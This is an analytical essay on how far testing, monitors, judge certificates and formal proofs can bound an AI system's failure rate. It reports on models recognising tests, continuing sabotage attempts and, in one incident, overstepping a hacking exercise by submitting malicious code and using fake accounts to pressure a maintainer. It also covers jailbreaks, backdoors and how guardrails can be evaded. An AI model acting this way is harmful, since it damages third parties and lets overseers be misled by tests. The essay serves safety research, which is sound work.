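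A developer's record can be a source of such trust, but a weak one. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, the same kind of calculation gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that it succeeds on the next. This probability is 92% after ten successes, and it assumes the new product resembles the old ones.

Fixing every observed failure also improves reliability less than one might expect, because frequent failures tend to appear first and the remaining faults are mostly rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which earlier tests could not have caught. This is a particular concern for neural networks, since further training can change their behaviour on tasks unrelated to the repair.

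Another idea is to multiply small probabilities. Suppose a model acts harmfully in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected harmful action occurs once in a million tasks. Butler and Finelli examined the same argument for systems in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

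The model and its monitor don't have to be independent if the developer measures the monitor's miss rate on the model's own harmful actions. But showing that this rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmful actions, and collecting them takes about 3 million tasks. Testing the model and monitor together would take just as many tasks. Harmful examples written by people are easier to collect, but they may also be easier for the monitor to detect.

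None of this sets a universal limit on what tests can show. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed one, although other researchers often credit them with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The failure rate a developer can support depends on the system, the testing budget and any other evidence, including proofs about the system's behaviour.

### Extrapolating from near misses

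A developer learns more from a test with no failures if they also know how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this by a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying.

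Their method uses the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each test query, from the probabilities the model assigns to words or from repeated answers.
2. Convert each q to the score −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
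4. Extend the line to the share that matters. For 100,000 future queries, this is one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln q by the same factor, where q is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose q is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst query in 1,000. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3. Applying that factor again gives a forecast of 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, and once more gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

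Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Other tests used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test query had made the harmful answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

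These forecasts come with no guarantee. They were too low about a third of the time, whereas a valid 95% limit is too low at most 5% of the time. They depend on only ten queries and assume that the tests already show how the tail behaves. A developer can check that assumption by forecasting from a tenth of the test queries and comparing the result with the rest. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations only up to a factor of about 1,000, while a widely used model may answer billions of queries a day. Repeated sampling also gets expensive when each task takes an agent hours.

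The method can still reveal a problem that a pass/fail count would miss. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, although no single query looks dangerous.

### When tests don't resemble use

Both the forecasts and the rule of three assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Of the assumptions in this section, this one is the least likely to hold in alignment.

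Suppose 0.1% of real tasks are of a kind that the tests leave out. The model might fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be 0.1%, a thousand times the target, no matter how many clean tests the developer has run. Tests that include every kind of task, but in the wrong proportions, can still bound the failure rate. If no task is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the limit rises at most tenfold, by the same argument used for the quantilizer's bound, and 30 million clean tests are enough. Developers can estimate such ratios from past traffic, but not for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

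Repeating the same prompts doesn't solve the problem. If 0.2% of prompts always cause a failure, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 14% chance of containing none of them. Three million answers to those 1,000 prompts could then all be free of failures even though the true failure rate is 0.2%.

Bounding how often a deployed model fails is difficult because nobody can draw a random sample from its future use. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Unlimited inputs alone don't prevent a bound on the failure rate, since the rule of three works for any number of possible inputs.

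Hostile users make this worse, because they search for inputs that cause failures. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) may be so unusual that random testing would never produce it, yet once someone finds it, thousands of people can copy it. Testers can search for such prompts too, but the results don't translate into a failure rate. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and still overlook others.

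Even small changes to a test can matter. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of research by any of four models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Souly, Kirk and colleagues did this work, has also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different models, but finding no sabotage from one set of starting points doesn't rule it out from the other.

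### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

These suspicions were most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. If they were random, the developer could make up for them by discarding the 29% and running 4.2 million tests instead of 3 million. A model could also recognise a test without showing it. If it recognises every test of some kind and behaves well only for that reason, more tests of that kind add no evidence, because the results would be clean whether or not the model was safe.

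A recent incident shows how hard such results are to interpret. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests allowed access to the open internet, with some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

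Nine out of 43 is 21% (95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%), but that rate applies only to these test conditions. In a related assessment, Anthropic called such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Tests that differ from ordinary use can therefore overstate how often a model fails, as well as understate it.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising tests. Counting the runs without an attack can't settle this, since either would produce more of them. A better experiment would vary how much the scenario looks like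 a test and keep everything else the same. AISI tried one such change by telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. This makes it less likely that the model attacked because it thought the target was simulated, although it may not have believed the message.

### Certificates for judges

People can't read 3 million transcripts, so the oracle in a large test is usually another language model, called a judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes certificates for judges that label responses safe or unsafe. Each certificate is an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how often the judge's label is wrong.

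They started from existing safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained only a small set of adjustments to each. They then rounded the adjustments to a few bits, compressed them and applied a PAC-Bayes bound based on the length of the resulting file. The original classifier adds nothing to this length because its developers had fixed it before anyone drew the new sample. In the most compact version for a 32-layer model, the adjustments take 64 bits and a shared scale takes 16, so describing the new training takes 80 bits plus a small overhead for the code.

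The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version of the classifier Qwen3Guard. Standard fine-tuning here means LoRA, a common method that trains many more parameters.

| Dataset | Training examples | Certified limit, compact judge | Test error, compact judge | Test error, standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
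| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

With 300,000 examples, the certificate is less than one percentage point above the measured error, which is tight for a bound that uses no held-out data. But the standard judges made fewer errors on every dataset, even though their certificates were all vacuous. Someone who chose the training method by its certificate would pick the less accurate judge each time.

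Lamb and colleagues also used certificates to choose among nine compact versions of a smaller classifier. The chosen versions had an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they chose by error on held-out examples. The largest increase in error was on Egida, from 16.8% with held-out examples to 20.4% with certificates.

Held-out tests also gave tighter guarantees once the researchers set aside about 10% of the examples in the two smallest datasets, or 1% in Aegis. On BeaverTails, the held-out and certified guarantees stayed within three percentage points of each other. For Egida, 10% is 79 examples, and a judge that got 8 of them wrong would have an exact 95% limit of about 18%, half the certified limit in the table. Certificates have the advantage when a developer can spare fewer examples than that.

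A certificate applies only while the monitored model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. Lamb and colleagues say that changing any of these requires a new calculation with a labelled sample from the new conditions. Training the monitored model to satisfy the judge is one such change, and it also turns the judge into a proxy reward that the model can learn to exploit. The certificate also depends on the human labels being correct, so it doesn't cover harms that the labellers missed.

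A certificate also does not limit how often the monitored model causes harm, or even how many harmful responses the judge misses. The certified error rate combines missed harms with false alarms. If half of all responses are harmful, the judge could miss about a third of them and still meet a limit of 16.9%. If only one response in a million is harmful, a judge that labelled everything safe would miss every harmful response but be wrong only once in a million responses, well within the certified limit.

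## What formal guarantees can add to an argument that an AI is aligned

Tests bound a model's failure rate only under conditions like those tested. Some researchers hope to go further with mathematical proof, while others have published theorems to argue that proof can't deliver safety either. Both sides make worst-case claims, so the relevance of those claims depends on their assumptions and on how far real systems are from the worst case.

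### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces a guarantee that other people can audit. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time grows.

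The world model is needed because most harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier could prove that an insulin pump's software never orders more than ten units, but not that the patient will be safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers rely on estimates and safety margins, which are much weaker than a proof about the world.

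### The argument over feasibility

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued against the Guaranteed Safe AI framework in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied to him and other critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Hatfield-Dodds first objects that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools to handle usefully. A proof that treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact also establishes nothing about the real network. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, largely concedes this in a comment on Ammann's post. He proposes a gatekeeper instead. However the AI computes a solution, it must supply a proof with it, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. Checking a proof is much easier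 than finding one, so the size of the network no longer matters. But this works only for tasks with a formal specification.

The next objection is that we don't know enough about the world to model it. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model just moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark to require DNA synthesis machines to have a proof that their products are safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro replies that nobody expected the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list them, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.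 That is feasible, but the board would still have to determine which sequences are safe.

Ammann replies more generally that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a safety proof can use that prediction if it is true. A model that allows for everything that could happen, and probably for much that couldn't, is called a sound over-approximation.

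An over-approximation is itself a worst-case bound, so it has slack. Suppose a tank starts at 20 degrees and must not exceed 50. It actually warms by one degree an hour, but the model allows for up to five. The verifier will then certify only six hours of unattended operation, although 30 would be safe. A tank operator can accept that margin, but it is harder to see how the method would cover a chatbot that might manipulate people. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allowed for every reaction a person might have, the verifier would probably reject every message.

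Ammann also suggests verifying the system's behavior over shorter periods and monitoring it in use. If observations contradict the world model, the system shuts down or hands over to a trusted backup. A critic who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems wrong to me, since the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring tests that model. But monitoring detects an error only after events have departed from the model, which may be too late if the action can't be undone.

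Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can include probabilities, so the guarantee may be that harm stays below some rate, not the failure rate of zero that some critics take the framework to promise.

Hatfield-Dodds's last criticism concerns using AI only as a tool that writes verified software. He likes the idea but doubts that such software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks a tool is too easy to turn into an agent, because anyone can ask it for the best next action, carry the action out and ask again. Omohundro replies that people could solve any problem they want solved with an AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. He agrees that people could turn tools into agents, and wants verified infrastructure that even a powerful agent couldn't subvert. His reply doesn't cover the many requests, such as "give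 me good advice", that nobody knows how to state formally.

Formal methods already work in closed domains such as aviation and railways. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used them to check part of the landing system of the Perseverance Mars rover. The check covered the logic of the design, but not the atmosphere, the terrain or a failed transistor. The critic from the workshop complained that advocates cite closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and general-purpose AI when they argue that guarantees are urgent. Ammann thinks the approach deserves serious investment, but doesn't expect it to deal with every risk from AI.

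In early 2025, even a defender of the approach accepted that it had no compelling demonstrations yet, though ARIA, a British research agency, was funding projects that could serve as tests. Omohundro was counting on AI to write the proofs, and that now looks much more realistic. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture of complexity theory and supplied a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Better theorem proving helps with the verifier, and AI may also help people write world models. But better theorem proving doesn't show whether a world model is true or whether a specification omits anything important.

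### A guardrail that checks each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that doesn't rely on a single world model. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause harm under each of many theories of the world, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold under any plausible theory.

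Each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i). As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns the priors into posterior weights, which rise for theories that predict the data well. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and goes down the list. It counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and all those above it. If i* is the true theory and α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

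true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

The proof has two steps:

1. The posterior weight of the true theory is P(i*) times the probability it gave the data, divided by the average probability that all the theories gave the data. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of this weight never rises on average. It starts at 1/P(i*), so the chance that it ever becomes 1/δ times as large is at most δ.
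2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below δP(i*), which is above α. The total weight of all theories is 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible, and the highest estimate can't be below its own.

The proof holds even when the data aren't independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. However, it assumes that the true theory is on the list.

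The setting α makes a large difference. Suppose there are three theories, which began with equal weights, and the agent is considering one action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.4%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail excludes theory C and the bound is 1%, which is less cautious than the average. With α = 0.01, it includes theory C and the bound is 60%. The guarantee holds with about 85% probability for α = 0.05 and about 97% for α = 0.01.

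With more theories, α has to be much smaller. For 1,024 equally weighted theories and 95% confidence, it must be below 0.00005. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior weight of 2^(−100), α must be below 4 × 10^(−32), and almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out can then block an action. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed for KL limits has the same problem.

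Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit that can explode. An agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 rounds. Each arm has ten yes/no features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards draws the agent towards the most dangerous arms. The comparison included a guardrail that uses the average probability of harm and one that uses the true probability, which would normally be unknown.

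With α close to zero, where the guarantee applies, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, even when the threshold for blocking was fairly high. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. In between, it performed much like the simple average, sometimes better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both. For 1,024 theories, the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001, so it probably didn't cover the more useful settings. The theoretical confidence widths for bandits were also too cautious, but a guardrail that is too permissive can be fatal.

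Relaxing α is also riskier than it appears, because at large values the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The bound was still above the true probability of harm more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer actions.

The blocking threshold also has to account for the number of actions. The agent often died even under the cheating guardrail when actions with up to a 10% chance of harm were permitted, since 25 actions at a 10% risk each would be fatal 93% of the time. To keep the total risk over a million actions below 1%, the threshold would have to be about one in 100 million per action.

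Bengio and colleagues list several other unsolved problems. It is hard to compute the posterior weights and to search, before every action, for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. In practice a neural network would have to estimate both, and the agent might learn to find actions that exploit the network's errors. The data on harm can also be misleading. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if one of them counts tampering as harmful.

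### Learning theory for alignment

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy tries to define alignment in terms that let regret bounds be proved. One obstacle is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 per round, while another either gives 2 per round or ends all reward permanently. An agent that tries the second lever may lose all future reward, while an agent that never tries it may miss out on 1 per round. No algorithm can have low regret in both cases without help. Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand decisions to a human adviser, and the guarantee then assumes that the adviser avoids such traps.

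Another obstacle is that the true theory may not be among the hypotheses considered. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues assumes that it is. Kosoy's approach, called infra-Bayesianism, avoids this assumption by using hypotheses that describe only part of the world and planning for the worst case consistent with them, but this may make the AI more cautious. People disagree about whether such theory is relevant to neural networks. Convex theory has been useful for setting learning rates even where its assumptions don't hold, but researchers found that out by training models, and the alignment theory has had few comparable tests.

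Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented at AAAI 2026, gives guarantees for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. The bound on violations assumes that the agent has learned to measure each goal with a small error and plans almost optimally. The strict ordering makes the first assumption demanding, because a small error in measuring deference can outweigh everything the agent has learned about its task.

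Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing a single proxy with many, and treat alignment as a problem of generalization. In their framework, Aligned-PAC, each proxy is a requirement with its own loss, source of examples and acceptable level of loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating people on ordinary roads and another for avoiding rare hazards. Keeping these separate prevents a small improvement on ordinary roads from hiding a failure on hazards, as it could in a single average. Generalization here means that a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones.

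For a finished model, the framework gives the number of tests. Draw N new requirements at random, test the model on k examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the acceptable level every time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test will reject any model that violates more than a share ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, if

N ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²).

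For 95% confidence, a share of 1% and a margin of 0.1, this means testing 600 requirements on 35 examples each. A requirement that the model violates by more than 0.1 has at least an even chance of failing on 35 examples. If the model violates more than 1% of requirements by that much, each requirement drawn has at least a 0.5% chance of failing, and all 600 would pass less than 5% of the time. This again uses the rule of three, applied to requirements as well as examples.

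A margin of 0.1 is generous, because a model could break every rule 10% of the time and still satisfy the certificate. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises k to 3,466, or about two million examples in total. Most of that increase comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a requirement allows no failures, an exact binomial calculation shows that only 69 examples are needed for an even chance of catching a failure rate above 1%.

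Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method based on boosting, but it puts extra weight on violated requirements instead of misclassified examples. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it runs. The proof assumes that some single model satisfies every requirement by a margin, and that training always produces a model nearly as good as the best one for the given weights. For 600 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1, the theorem's recommended number of rounds is about 30,000, and each round trains a new model. Far fewer might be enough in practice, so this bound is not a good way to choose the number of rounds.

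The theorem about training covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must be trained on before it will satisfy new ones. The test of a finished model avoids that problem, but its guarantee applies only to the population from which the requirements are drawn. If nobody thought to include manipulation in that population, a model that manipulates people can pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI to generate requirements, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the model under test.

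### Theorems that say it can't be done

A negative theorem can mislead in the same way as a loose bound. It may prove that there is a system on which every method fails, even though that system is nothing like the ones people build.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper needs finite, machine-checkable evidence for every decision. If a program performs a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running it. But no set of rules can certify all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. More generally, a program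 can run any computation and perform the forbidden action only if the computation ends, and Turing proved that no method can always predict whether a computation will end.

A time limit makes the problem solvable, since the gatekeeper can run each program for the full time allowed. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, because a program could run a faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

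Pérez-Acle also measured how often these difficulties arise, using 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved almost at once. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, watching 16 missed 2.9%, and watching 32 missed 0.2%. No unsafe program got past a test of 128 steps or more. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a capable AI trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it wouldn't write programs at random.

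The gatekeeper doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe, however. It can reject any program that comes without a proof of safety, as the part of the Linux kernel that screens small add-on programs does. Omohundro's gatekeeper works the same way. This approach turns away some safe programs, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Pérez-Acle also draws the lesson that people who write rules should expect some to be easier to certify than others. A rule that a program must call an audit function before it changes any data is easier to certify than a rule that it must never do harm, because a finite record can show that the program made the call, but no finite record of a program that is still running can show that it will never do harm.

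*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes much broader claims, including that safe policies are almost impossible to find and that checking them is intractable. Several of its arguments don't support these conclusions.

The main hardness proof builds a policy that is safe on an input exactly when a logical formula is true for it. Checking that the policy is always safe then means checking that the formula is always true, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. For inputs of m bits, the proof covers only tolerated failure rates below 2^(−m). Yao says high-stakes systems need a rate of one in a billion and that this is in the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. For longer inputs, the proof doesn't apply to that rate, and a few billion random tests could support a claim that the policy meets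 it.

Another argument uses a policy whose unsafe behaviour is hidden by a secret cryptographic key. In Yao's construction, the policy is unsafe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. A backdoor with a very rare trigger, like those that worry Dalrymple and colleagues, is a much more serious obstacle.

Yao also claims that the safe policies of a neural network have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen weights would never produce one. Yao argues in the proof that a small change to the weights can always make a safe policy unsafe. But a policy with a safety margin stays safe if the change is small enough. In Yao's own simulation, about 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. That is rare, but training doesn't choose policies at random.

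Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable AI systems search for unusual situations to exploit. This is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs but not the worst policies, since a developer has to verify only the policy they have trained. They can also train it to be easy to verify, as interval bound propagation does for image classifiers.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time. Many claims that problems are hard had relied on it. Pérez-Acle's main theorems don't, because they rest on the halting problem and on programs that refer to themselves. Yao doesn't mention the hypothesis. His formal result is only that an efficient checker would also solve every problem in a large class believed to be hard, and the refutation doesn't affect that result. But he also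 says that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. That claim needs a stronger assumption, and the usual one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. Under their strict definitions, an accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and a human-level system always matches or exceeds human ability. The result rules out a perfect system of this kind, but we can infer little from it alone about a system that is wrong once in a million answers.

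### Where a guarantee fits in a safety argument

A proof about an AI system covers one part of the argument that it is safe. If the system causes harm, then either it violated the specification or the harm was of a kind that the specification allows. If it violated the specification, then either the proof permitted this with some small probability or the world model was wrong. By the union bound,

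probability of harm ≤ probability that the proof allows + probability that the world model is wrong + probability of harm that the specification allows.

Suppose the three terms are one in a billion, one in 1,000 and one in 100. They add up to about 1.1%, and a better proof that made the first term a thousand times smaller would barely change that total. A developer who reports only the first term leaves out nearly all the risk.

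The formula also implies that a proof is worth having where people can make the other two terms small. The DNA synthesis machine is a good candidate because its world model has to cover only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it, and its specification is a list of what the machine may make. The proof can establish that the software makes nothing outside the list, even if the request comes from an AI far more capable than the people who wrote the software. Engineers can make this guarantee more likely to hold by keeping the verified part small and requiring every order to pass through it.

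The proof also requires people to write down their assumptions, so others can check them for mistakes. A biologist can ask whether someone could join several permitted sequences into a dangerous one, and an engineer can ask what happens if someone opens the case and replaces a chip.

The third term is the hardest to reduce for a general-purpose assistant. A verifier can find contradictions in a specification, and tests on new requirements can expose some omissions, but a proof can only show whether the system meets the specification as written. The people who will have to live with the system need to judge whether the specification describes what they want, and they may change their minds once they see what the system does.
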